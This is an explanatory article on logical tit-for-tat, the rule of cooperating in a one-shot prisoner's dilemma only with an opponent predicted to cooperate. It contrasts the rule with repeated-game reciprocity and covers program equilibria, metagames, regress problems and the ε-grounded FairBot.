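# Logical tit-for-tat: cooperating only with agents predicted to cooperate, and how it differs from reciprocity in repeated games

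## The prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and the rule of matching a prediction

Logical tit-for-tat is a game-theory rule for playing the prisoner's dilemma once, in which a player cooperates if they predict that the other player will cooperate with them, and otherwise defects. It is named after tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated play that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Both rules return like for like, but logical tit-for-tat responds to a prediction of the other player's current move instead of a move already made. Much of the exact work on the one-shot rule concerns players who hand their choice to a computer program, since one can read a program and try to work out what it will do.

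### The one-shot game

In the story behind the game, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or confess, which counts as defecting. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the prison sentences.

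Each cell in the table below lists your payoff first and the other player's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most writers add that R must exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. That condition holds here because 2 exceeds 1.5.

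Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it does better against every move the other player could make. The same argument applies to the other player, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

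Defecting earns more than cooperating however likely the other player is to cooperate. If that probability is q, cooperating earns 2q points on average and defecting earns 2q + 1. Even a certain forecast that the other player will cooperate therefore gives no reason to cooperate, as long as their move stays the same whichever way you choose. The dominance argument depends on this assumption, which fails for later rounds of repeated play because the other player's next move can depend on your present one.

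### Playing again and again

Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and let the discount factor δ be the weight of the next round relative to the current one. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) gives two reasons to discount future payoffs: people care less about them than about present ones, and the relationship may end. One point in every round is then worth a total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Multiplying such a total by (1 − δ) turns it into an average per round, which makes strategies easy to compare.

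Now let the other player use tit-for-tat. If you cooperate throughout, you average 2. If you always defect, you get 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, because the other player copies your defections. Your average is

3(1 − δ) + 1·δ = 3 − 2δ,

and this is no better than 2 once δ is at least 1/2. When δ is 0.9, for instance, the constant defector averages only 1.2.

A more careful exploiter would alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. Against tit-for-tat this yields 3, 0, 3, 0, …, since each defection meets a cooperative move and each cooperative move meets retaliation for the previous defection. The total is 3/(1 − δ²) and the average is 3/(1 + δ), which is no better than the 2 from constant cooperation once δ is at least 1/2. Checking constant defection and alternation is enough because a tit-for-tat player is always about to either cooperate or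 defect, and only your last move determines which. Some best reply therefore assigns one fixed move to each of those two situations, and from a cooperative start such replies amount to cooperating throughout, defecting throughout or alternating. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. The two checks happen to give the same bound for the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constant defection stops beating constant cooperation at δ = 1/2, but alternation does so only at 2/3.

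A tit-for-tat player may do better by not carrying out the threat to retaliate. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake. If the other retaliates, as the strategy requires, the two fall into alternating defections, and the retaliator averages 3/(1 + δ) from then on. Forgiving the mistake would restore an average of 2, which is more whenever δ exceeds 1/2. Retaliation and initial cooperation are both worthwhile only when δ is exactly 1/2. Game theorists call a pair of strategies subgame perfect if it is in equilibrium after every possible history, including those with mistakes. In *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kalai, Samet and Stanford derived the conditions under which a pair of tit-for-tat players meets this stricter test, and concluded that the sensitivity to the discount factor appears to disqualify such equilibria as reasonable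 solutions.

Tit-for-tat is famous more because of experiments than because of these derivations. Around 1980 Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played every entry against every other. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 62, and tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat came first in about 63 per cent of the runs. It did less well when they flipped 1 per cent of moves at random, and in a field of 272 strategies it did not reach the top sixteen. The original entrants were mostly cooperative, which helped tit-for-tat.

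Axelrod did not tell the entrants to the second tournament how long their matches would last, because cooperation breaks down when both players know in advance which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, nothing follows the tenth, so both players treat that round as a one-shot game and defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and since cooperating then would not prevent defection in the tenth, they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every one before it, back to the first. Cooperation can survive if each round may be the last but probably is not.

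Tit-for-tat is one of many ways for patient players to sustain cooperation. The folk theorem, which circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, says that if δ is close enough to 1, players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the worst the others can impose. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the cells in the table produces them. The worst the other player can impose here is 1, since you can always get at least 1 by defecting, and the other player can keep you from getting more by also defecting. Averages of 2 and 2 therefore qualify. So do averages of about 2.25 and 1.5, which arise if both players cooperate in three rounds out of four and the same player alone defects in the fourth. Each player deters the other from departing from this pattern by threatening to defect forever afterwards. Mutual defection in every round is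 also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation over the other outcomes.

### Matching a forecast

In a single round, there is no earlier move to copy and no later move in which to retaliate, so a player of logical tit-for-tat relies on a prediction of what the other player will do. Axelrod explicitly left this possibility out of his book. He assumed that players cannot be sure what the other will do on a given move, and noted that this rules out the option to "make the same choice as the other is about to make", which belongs to Nigel Howard's 1971 "metagame analysis". Logical tit-for-tat is essentially that option, except that the player acts on a prediction that may be wrong.

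A player who follows the rule and predicts correctly always makes the same move as the opponent, so only two of the table's four outcomes are possible, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. An opponent who knows this gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so does better to cooperate. The dominance argument compared 3 with 2 and 1 with 0 on the assumption that the other player's move was fixed, but an accurate predictor's move depends on what the opponent will do.

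A predictor that correctly forecasts cooperation could defect and collect 3 points instead of 2. A predictor that follows the rule therefore appears to score one point less than it could whenever the rule leads to mutual cooperation. Whether a rational player could still follow the rule is a separate question from whether the rule would produce cooperation.

*Inducible Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2012) assumes away the predictor's temptation to defect. In its model, one player has a detector that signals, with some chance of error, which move the opponent is about to make. This player pledges in advance to cooperate on a signal of cooperation and defect on a signal of defection, a policy the paper calls "probabilistic tit-for-tat". The opponent knows how reliable the detector is and believes the pledge. If the detector is good enough, cooperating becomes the opponent's best reply, even in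 a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Brams and Kilgour found that the same policy can stabilise an otherwise unstable cooperative outcome in 20 of the 57 distinct two-by-two games of conflict. However, the result depends on the pledge being credible, and the model has only one predictor, since the opponent chooses without a forecast. If both players made their moves depend on forecasts, each forecast would have to take account of the other.

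"Logical tit-for-tat" is an informal name, not an established technical term. Brams and Kilgour describe their aim as putting tit-for-tat into a simultaneous-choice framework. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, use the phrase "an instantaneous version of tit-for-tat", and Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, argues that a program he designed for one-shot games resembles the repeated-game strategy. The idea is much the same in each case, but the methods of prediction differ.

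### Programs that read each other

Program games specify what a predictor can observe, which the word "predict" leaves vague. Each player submits a computer program without having seen the other player's. Each program then receives the text of the other as input and outputs a move, cooperate or defect, and the players collect the payoffs in the table. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds the technical condition that the programs must finish running against each other with probability 1, since a program that never stops outputs no move and leaves the payoffs undefined.

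Players submit their programs without having seen each other's, so they still choose simultaneously in the usual sense. The essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, which calls this setting "open-source games", argues that the flow of information often matters more than the order in which events happen. In an ordinary simultaneous game, neither move can respond to the other, and in a game with turns, the later move can respond to the earlier one. In a program game, each move can depend on the program that produces the other.

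The simplest program to exploit this compares two pieces of text:

```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose your opponent has submitted this program. If you submit an exact copy, both programs find a match and cooperate, and you get 2. If you submit anything else, your opponent's program finds a mismatch and defects, so you get at most 1. A copy is therefore a best reply to the original, and two copies form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

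The payoffs in the table are the same, and defecting still scores one point more against any fixed move by the opponent, but the players now choose programs instead of moves. A program that always defects does not dominate the alternatives, because it scores 1 against the copy-checking program while a copy scores 2. Similarly, Axelrod proved that when the future matters enough in repeated play, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player is using. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does in the repeated game.

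Several people arrived at this construction. Kovarik and colleagues credit McAfee (1984) and later authors. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, attribute the concept to J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (not the Howard of metagame analysis), and its further formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz's version, as Fortnow (2008) describes it, allowed only programs without loops, so that every program was sure to finish. Under this restriction, Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for games played once. Any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as the worst the others can impose.

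The proof extends the copy-checking idea. The players agree on a program text that carries out some chosen behaviour when the two programs match and punishes when they do not. To produce the unequal split from the repeated game, for example, the text makes one player cooperate with probability 3/4 and the other always cooperate, and it defects against any program that differs. The players then expect 2.25 and 1.5, the same averages that took a cycle of four rounds in the repeated game, and a player who submits a different program gets at most 1.

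The copy-checking program is a very narrow version of logical tit-for-tat. Its user has good grounds to expect cooperation only from an opponent running an identical program, which must produce the same move given the same input. The copy-checking program defects against all other opponents without trying to predict their moves, even those that would have cooperated.

In practice, the copy-checking program fails over trivial differences in text. Suppose two players both decide to submit it, but one types an extra space at the end of a line. The program still works the same way, but the two texts are no longer equal, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2. A comment or a renamed variable would have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues, who call the program CliqueBot, give the example of two communities whose slightly different versions defect on each other. Kovarik and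 colleagues add that the method needs access to the full source code and exceptionally careful coordination on which program to use. Coordinating that closely would already solve a good part of the players' problem.

A program that responded to another program's behaviour rather than its exact text would treat the two versions alike. To do so, it would have to predict what the other program will do, and the other program may be trying to predict what it will do.

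## When each player predicts the other: how the regress arises

Prediction is simplest when only one player does it. One player chooses a move without predicting anything, and the other predicts that move perfectly and matches it. The first player therefore does best to cooperate. But if both players try to match each other's predicted move, neither has chosen a move for the other to predict.

### One-sided prediction

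J. V. Howard described the one-sided case using computers of different speeds. In his imaginary tournament, each program reads its opponent's text and has a limited time to compute. A program on a fast computer always has time to calculate how a program on a slow computer will play against it, and can then make the same move. Howard called this rule TAT-FOR-TAT. He pointed out that someone who writes the slow computer's program and has a listing of the fast computer's program does best to cooperate with it, despite the dominance argument for defecting.

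The slow program he proposed compares its opponent's text with a stored copy of TAT-FOR-TAT and with its own text. It cooperates if either matches and otherwise defects. If several people write slightly different slow programs on this plan, TAT-FOR-TAT scores 2 against everyone it meets, provided it also recognises its own copies. A slow program scores 2 against TAT-FOR-TAT and its own copies, but only 1 against the other slow programs, so the fast programs do best.

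The stored listing also removes the fast program's incentive to forecast cooperation and then defect. A program that did this would have a different text from TAT-FOR-TAT, so the slow program would defect against it, and it would get 1 instead of the 3 for defecting against a cooperator.

Without such a check, one-sided matching fails even if the matcher sees the other player's move perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with David Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer who decides first is Row, and the one who decides second is Column. Row simply cooperates or defects, but Column can respond to Row's move and so has four possible policies. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

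| | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column matches | Column does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If Column matches, Row does best to cooperate. But if Row cooperates, Column does better to switch from matching to always defecting, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. In the only equilibrium, Row defects and Column always defects. A symmetrical version, in which a referee decides at random who goes first, gives each player eight policies and leads to the same result. Row should therefore cooperate only if Column cannot abandon the matching policy, or if Row can detect a switch and respond to it, as Howard's slow programs do.

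### Two programs that run each other

Now let both players submit a program that finds out what the other will do by running it:

```
def A(opponent):
    return opponent(A)

def B(opponent):
    return opponent(B)
```

When A meets B, it has to run B with A as the opponent. B's only instruction is to run its own opponent, which is A. The calls go as follows:

```
A(B) needs the result of B(A)
B(A) needs the result of A(B)
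A(B) needs the result of B(A)
...
```

The third line repeats the first, and the pattern continues without end, so neither program ever returns a move. A faster computer would make the calls more quickly but still never finish. TAT-FOR-TAT avoided this regress only because the slow programs never ran it. They compared its text with a stored copy and returned a move, which the fast program could then match.

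Howard considered a program that simulates its opponent for up to N steps, matches the result if the simulation finishes, and defects if it does not. A program with a larger N can forecast more opponents. Howard concluded that however complicated a program is, another can forecast it, but that no "godlike program" is superior to all the others.

These programs always halt, but they do not cooperate with each other. Suppose that one has a limit of 100 steps and the other a limit of 1,000, and that simulating a step takes at least one step. After 100 steps the second program is still running its own simulation, so the first stops and defects. The second program either finishes simulating the first and copies its defection, or runs out of steps and defects. Two programs with the same limit also defect, because neither can finish simulating the other in time.

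Changing the fallback from defection to cooperation would make both pairs cooperate, but it would also make the program easy to exploit. An opponent could count to a large number until the simulation ran out, then defect and collect 3. A program can instead make the length of the chain random by cooperating outright with a small probability each time it is called.

### Two outcomes satisfy the rule

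The endless calls are a problem of computation, but there is also a logical problem that would remain even if the players had unlimited computing power. If a and b stand for the two players' moves, one player's rule requires that a = b and the other's requires that b = a, which is the same condition. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and in either case each player's prediction of the other is true. The rules don't determine which outcome occurs, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia makes about two players who each imitate the other.

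If you cut the chain of predictions short, the outcome depends on what you assume at the end of it. Suppose you predict me by considering what I predict about you, and so on for n steps, and then assume a move for the last player. Each earlier player copies the move predicted for the next player, so you make the move you assumed for the last one.

| Number of nested predictions | Your move if you assume cooperation at the bottom | Your move if you assume defection at the bottom |
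|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | defect |
| 2 | cooperate | defect |
| 3 | cooperate | defect |
| any n | cooperate | defect |

Thinking further ahead therefore does not help. If one player assumes cooperation at the bottom of the regress and the other assumes defection, the first cooperates and gets 0 while the second defects and gets 3. Both predictions turn out false. Two players who reason this way need to share a starting assumption, and the rule does not supply one.

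The same difficulty arises when people reason about each other without programs. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues for cooperation between players who reason alike, such as Alice and Bob. If Alice knows what Bob will do, and knows that he will do the same as she does, then she already knows what she will do and has no decision left to make. The essay takes this as a sign that unlimited reasoning power is an incoherent assumption, and instead considers players whose reasoning has a very high limit. But a higher limit only lengthens the chain in the table. The players reach cooperation through a further step, in which they compare the two outcomes still possible and choose the better one.

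Several commenters on the essay objected, correctly, that ordinary game theory does not give the players this knowledge. In a game of "complete information", the players know each other's options and payoffs but need not know how the other player reasons. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who accepts the dominance argument needs to know only their own payoffs and doesn't need to predict the other player's move. The regress begins when both players make their moves depend on what they predict.

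### Opponents that do the opposite

Some pairs of rules have no self-consistent outcome. Suppose you are a matcher, who does what you predict I will do, and I am a contrarian, who does the opposite of what I predict you will do. Your prediction is right only if our moves are the same, and mine is right only if they differ, so one of us must be wrong. The next table shows whether each of the four outcomes is self-consistent for each pairing of a matcher with a contrarian.

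| Outcome | Two matchers | A matcher and a contrarian | Two contrarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | self-consistent | not self-consistent | not self-consistent |
| First cooperates, second defects | not self-consistent | not self-consistent | self-consistent |
| First defects, second cooperates | not self-consistent | not self-consistent | self-consistent |
| Both defect | self-consistent | not self-consistent | not self-consistent |

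Against a contrarian, a matcher's choice depends on how many nested predictions it makes. If it assumes cooperation at the deepest level, it cooperates with one nested prediction, defects with two or three, and cooperates with four. This four-step pattern repeats as the depth increases, so adding more predictions never produces a stable answer.

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces the regress with two contrarians and concludes that the question of what they do has no answer. The table shows two self-consistent outcomes, each with one cooperator and one defector. However, the essay also assumes that its two players will make the same decision, which rules out both outcomes. Two identical programs that use no randomness and receive identical inputs also cannot reach either outcome, since they must return the same move.

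Randomness helps in both cases if the players predict probabilities rather than moves. If a matcher cooperates with probability p and a contrarian with probability q, their rules require p = q and q = 1 − p, which both hold when p and q are 1/2. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and each player gets 1.5 on average. This solution is consistent, but the matcher now matches only the contrarian's probability of cooperating, not its actual move.

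### Metagames

Nigel Howard's metagame analysis lets players respond to each other without a loop. He set it out in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), but Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit-for-tat to Axelrod's tournaments, had already discussed it in "Escape from Paradox" (*Scientific American*, 1967). Rapoport had earlier argued that two fully rational players must choose alike and should therefore cooperate. According to J. V. Howard, Rapoport did not press that argument strongly and later supported metagame analysis instead.

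Metagames add layers of responses to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose an action. In the first metagame, Column chooses a response to Row's action, which gives the four policies in the farmers' table. In the second, Row chooses whether to cooperate or defect against each of those four policies, so Row has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies. The full table has 4 × 16 = 64 cells.

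A policy for Row can be written as four letters, giving Row's action when Column always cooperates, always defects, matches Row's action, or does the opposite, in that order. DDCD, for example, means that Row cooperates only if Column matches. If Column does match, Row cooperates, so Column cooperates too, and each player gets 2. Four of Row's sixteen policies are enough to show how the game works.

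| Row's policy | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column matches | Column does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DDDD | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| CDCD | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| DDCD | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Suppose that Row uses DDCD and Column matches Row's action, a policy called tit-for-tat. Both players then cooperate and get 2. Column would get only 0 by always cooperating, 1 by always defecting and 0 by doing the opposite of Row. Row cannot get more than 2 against tit-for-tat, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

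In the first metagame, Column could gain by switching from tit-for-tat to constant defection, because Row's action would not change. In the second, under Row's policy DDCD, Row defects in response to that switch, and Column's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Cooperation needs both layers because Column's policy makes it worthwhile for Row to cooperate, and Row's policy makes it worthwhile for Column to keep matching Row's action.

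The 64 cells contain three equilibria. In two of them, both players cooperate, with Column using tit-for-tat and Row using either DDCD or CDCD, which differ only in how Row treats an unconditional cooperator. In the third, Row uses DDDD, Column always defects and each player gets 1. Column has some reason to expect Row to use DDCD, because it does at least as well as each of Row's other fifteen policies whatever Column chooses. Column's best reply to DDCD is tit-for-tat, so there is some reason to expect cooperation. Nigel Howard also showed that a cooperative equilibrium exists if Row and Column swap roles, and that every higher level of the hierarchy has one.

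The layers prevent the endless calls that the two matching programs make. Column's tit-for-tat takes an action as its input, not a policy, so Row can learn how it behaves by running it on cooperation and then on defection, and both runs finish. Row's policy takes Column's policy as its input, but nothing in the game takes Row's policy as an input, so no rule ever has to process itself.

An obvious objection is that this replaces a simultaneous choice with a sequence of moves. To work out the result in any cell of the table, we start with Column's policy, use it to find Row's action, and then use Row's action to find Column's. It looks as if Column announces a policy, Row acts, and Column acts last, unlike the situation of two prisoners held separately.

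The reply is that both players choose their policies simultaneously, and neither knows which one the other has chosen. A policy only states what to do in each case that might arise. A chess strategy likewise specifies a response to every move the opponent might make, and using one doesn't require knowing the opponent's moves in advance.

This answers the objection about choosing policies, but not about carrying them out. A chess player sees the opponent's move before responding to it. Similarly, for Row to act on DDCD, Row's action must depend on the policy Column has actually chosen, and Column's action must in turn depend on Row's. The prisoners have no channel that would create this dependence. If they did, they would be playing a different game with the same payoffs. Program games provide the channel explicitly by giving each program the text of the other.

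The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions what a rational player should conclude from the metagame. Even if two players could read each other's intentions, it is unclear how they would decide which level of the hierarchy to play, or who would play tit-for-tat and who would respond to it. If both chose tit-for-tat, each would again be trying to match the other. It is also unclear why a player should expect the other to carry out an intention when ignoring it would bring a better payoff. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, called his solution "descriptive, not normative", so it need not be read as advice to the prisoners.

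The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided some of these doubts by asking how to design a player instead of how to play. A program follows its instructions even where its author would prefer to ignore them. Danielson also did not confine his programs to a fixed level in the hierarchy. One of them approximates a rule proposed by David Gauthier (CDCD in the table), which is to cooperate if the other player would cooperate in response and otherwise to defect. Danielson's version cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. But without fixed levels, programs can again loop endlessly, and against some opponents this one cannot produce a move.

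### Reasons that refer to the choice itself

Nigel Howard's layers resemble a remedy that Bertrand Russell proposed for logical paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Russell arranged statements in a hierarchy of types so that none could refer to itself. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) argued for a similar restriction on the reasons a person may use when deciding what to do.

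Gaifman began with a puzzle in which Adam may take one or both of two boxes that contain $10 each. A trustworthy and perfectly logical man promises him a further $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking both boxes is clearly rational, so Adam thinks of taking only one. But if taking one box earns the $100, it is rational, and so it does not earn the $100. Taking both boxes to get the bonus fails for the same reason. Gaifman compared this to the Liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false."

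In a companion puzzle, the man offers the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and receives the bonus, and no contradiction follows. Yet the bonus cannot give him an extra reason to take both. If opening the second box takes effort, he should put in no more than $10 worth, since doing more would be irrational and would lose him the bonus. Gaifman compared this case to the Truth Teller, the sentence that says of itself that it is true. One can call that sentence true or false without contradiction, but nothing makes it true or false. Gaifman considered it as defective as the Liar.

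A matcher facing a contrarian is much like the Liar sentence ("this sentence is false"), because assuming that either player makes a given move implies that the player makes the opposite one. Two matchers are closer to the Truth Teller ("this sentence is true"), because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are each self-consistent, but nothing else supports either outcome.

In Gaifman's third example, Eve is deciding whether to lend money to Clive. She follows the advice of anyone who has made at least five predictions and been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise she follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, warns her that Clive will not repay, and also predicts that Eve will lend anyway. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, so under Eve's policy she should have ignored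 the advice and lent the money. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89 per cent, so she should have taken the advice and refused. Gaifman's solution is for Eve to disregard the prediction about herself when deciding. Cassandra's record then stays at seven out of eight, which is above 80 per cent, so Eve follows her advice and refuses the loan.

The acyclicity principle generalises this. Reasons for choosing an option may refer to the available options, but they may not depend on the act of choosing, either directly or through a chain of other reasons. Gaifman made an exception for reasons based on what a choice conveys to someone else, as when you meet a friend at the airport so that she will know you came. The principle also implies that, while deliberating, people should not estimate how likely they are to choose each option.

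Gaifman criticized an argument that Rapoport put forward and Douglas Hofstadter later made well known: both players are rational, so they will choose alike, so each should cooperate. This argument uses a premise about what I will choose in order to decide what I will choose. It also fails if continued, because once I conclude that the other player will cooperate, I can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, and the other player can reason the same way. Gaifman made the same criticism of the argument that identical twins should cooperate because they think alike.

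Gaifman allowed that a player could cooperate because of independent evidence that the two players' moves go together, but similarity between the players is not such evidence. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms will come up heads about equally often, but the result of one toss doesn't help predict the other. Gaifman was willing to act on overwhelming evidence of a connection, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it forecast that you would leave a second box behind. He favoured leaving the second box. The one-sided case at the start of this section seems to pass his test too, since the first player knows that the matcher's move depends on theirs.

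Suppose you and I each try to match the other. I would cooperate because you will, and you would cooperate because I will, so my choice would be among its own reasons. The principle rules this out, so we each need a reason from outside the loop. Gaifman thought that in a single prisoner's dilemma between independent players, the available reason was the dominance argument for defecting.

It is less clear that the principle counts against programs that predict each other. A program does not deliberate, and its author can submit it simply because it scores 2 against the likely opponents and the alternatives score less. That reason concerns what the program will do, not the author's act of choosing it. The author still has to make sure that the program halts and reaches the better of the two self-consistent outcomes.

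### Loops in strategic time

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* takes a more favourable view of such loops. Besides simultaneous and sequential decisions, it also covers pairs in which each decision can depend on the other. It calls such a pair a loop in strategic time, which follows the flow of information instead of the clock. In a diagram of that flow, the farmers' game has an arrow from Row to Column, and two programs that read each other have arrows both ways. The essay notes that compositional game theory, which uses arrow diagrams to build complicated games from simpler ones, can represent simultaneous and sequential decisions but not the loop.

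In a loop of this kind, each player makes their move because of the other's. This differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would want to change their move if they learned the other's. Two matchers who both cooperate form a loop, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

The essay calls a loop stable if some pair of outputs satisfies it and unstable if none does. In its thought experiment, a program can consult a "crystal ball" about its opponent. In an unstable loop, any crystal ball must give an answer that is either wrong or unconnected to the truth. In a stable loop, the crystal ball can be right, but there is often more than one correct answer it could give. The essay therefore proposes a tool that takes a program, that program's input, and a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. The tool would look for a proof that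 the program returns the most preferred output, then the next, and so on down the list, and report an error if it found no proof.

The list is there because a purely neutral predictor cannot choose between two self-fulfilling predictions. The essay compares two programs. The first cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and the second defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. The second sounds more generous, but it defects against a copy of itself, while the first cooperates with its copy, because each program succeeds in proving the self-consistent outcome it looks for.

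The essay cites Mayhem as evidence that such tools are feasible. Mayhem won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, by finding and repairing software faults without human help. It traces the possible paths through a program from input to output. Its success supports the idea that one program can predict another, but only in the one-sided case, because the programs it analysed were not trying to predict Mayhem.

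Ranking the outcomes works well for two matchers, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It would not help two contrarians, since each of their self-consistent outcomes gives 3 to one player and 0 to the other, and the players would rank them in opposite orders.

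## Ending the regress by simulation with a small chance of cooperating outright

Two programs that run each other never return a move, because every call waits for another call. Oesterheld solved this with the ε-grounded FairBot, which each time it runs has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

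```
def FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(FairBot)
```

The FairBot follows logical tit-for-tat except when it cooperates outright, and it predicts what the other program will do by simulating it. To run the simulation, it must give the opponent its own text as input, which program games usually provide. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, adds that the game doesn't have to provide it, because one can write a program that reproduces its own text.

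### How two copies reach cooperation

Let A and B be two copies of the FairBot with ε = 0.05. Each call draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.05. One possible run of A goes like this:

```
A(B) draws 0.62, so it runs B(A)
    B(A) draws 0.31, so it runs A(B)
        A(B) draws 0.03, so it cooperates
    B(A) copies this and cooperates
A(B) copies this and cooperates
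```

This run determines only A's move. B makes its own random draws in the real game, so its chain of simulations may be longer or shorter than A's.

The chain is still going after n calls with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. When ε is 0.05, the probability is 36 per cent after 20 calls and 0.6 per cent after 100. Each copy therefore halts with probability 1, although no fixed number of calls is always enough. The first call always takes place, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same average length. The average number of calls, N, therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. When ε is 0.05, each player's move takes 20 program runs on average.

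Both copies of the FairBot always cooperate. The number of nested predictions is random, but the innermost call cooperates outright, and every other call copies the one below it. Unlike a program that cooperates when a step limit runs out, the FairBot makes its random draw before it runs the opponent, so nothing the opponent computes can make outright cooperation more likely.

The two programs can differ in details such as an extra space or a renamed variable, because the FairBot responds to what its opponent does, not to its text. The two players can also choose different values of ε. According to Oesterheld, one of the values can be zero as long as the other is not, although the chain then takes about twice as long to end. Cooper and colleagues add that simulation works on programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, since the FairBot only has to run its opponent,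 not understand it. The FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based programs described later. It nearly always defects against the copy-checking program, because that program finds a mismatch and defects.

### Why cooperation is the best reply

Suppose your opponent has submitted an ε-grounded FairBot, and your program has probability c of cooperating with it. When the FairBot simulates your program, it supplies the same input as in the real game, so the simulated copy also cooperates with probability c. The FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c.

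The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 have a convenient structure. Starting from 1 point, you gain 2 if the other player cooperates and lose 1 if you cooperate yourself. Your expected payoff is

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 1 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with c, so it is highest, at 2, when you are certain to cooperate. A copy of the FairBot is certain to cooperate, so no program does better against the original, and two copies form a program equilibrium. The proof covers every program that halts against the FairBot, because a program's design affects the result only through c.

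At ε = 1/2 every value of c gives a payoff of 2, so two copies are still in equilibrium. Above 1/2 the FairBot cooperates outright so often that defecting against it scores higher than cooperating. This bound depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses 4, 3, 1 and 0, which make the other player's cooperation worth 3 points instead of 2 and raise the bound to 2/3.

A constant defector has c = 0 and earns 1 + 2ε against the FairBot, or 1.10 when ε is 0.05. The FairBot gets 0 in the 5 per cent of games where it cooperates and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.95. Always defecting would have earned it 1, so someone sure of meeting a defector should not submit a FairBot.

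Suppose the opponent is either a FairBot or a constant defector, with probability x of being a FairBot. Submitting a FairBot earns 2x + 0.95(1 − x) on average, and submitting a constant defector earns 1.10x + (1 − x). The FairBot does better once x exceeds 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

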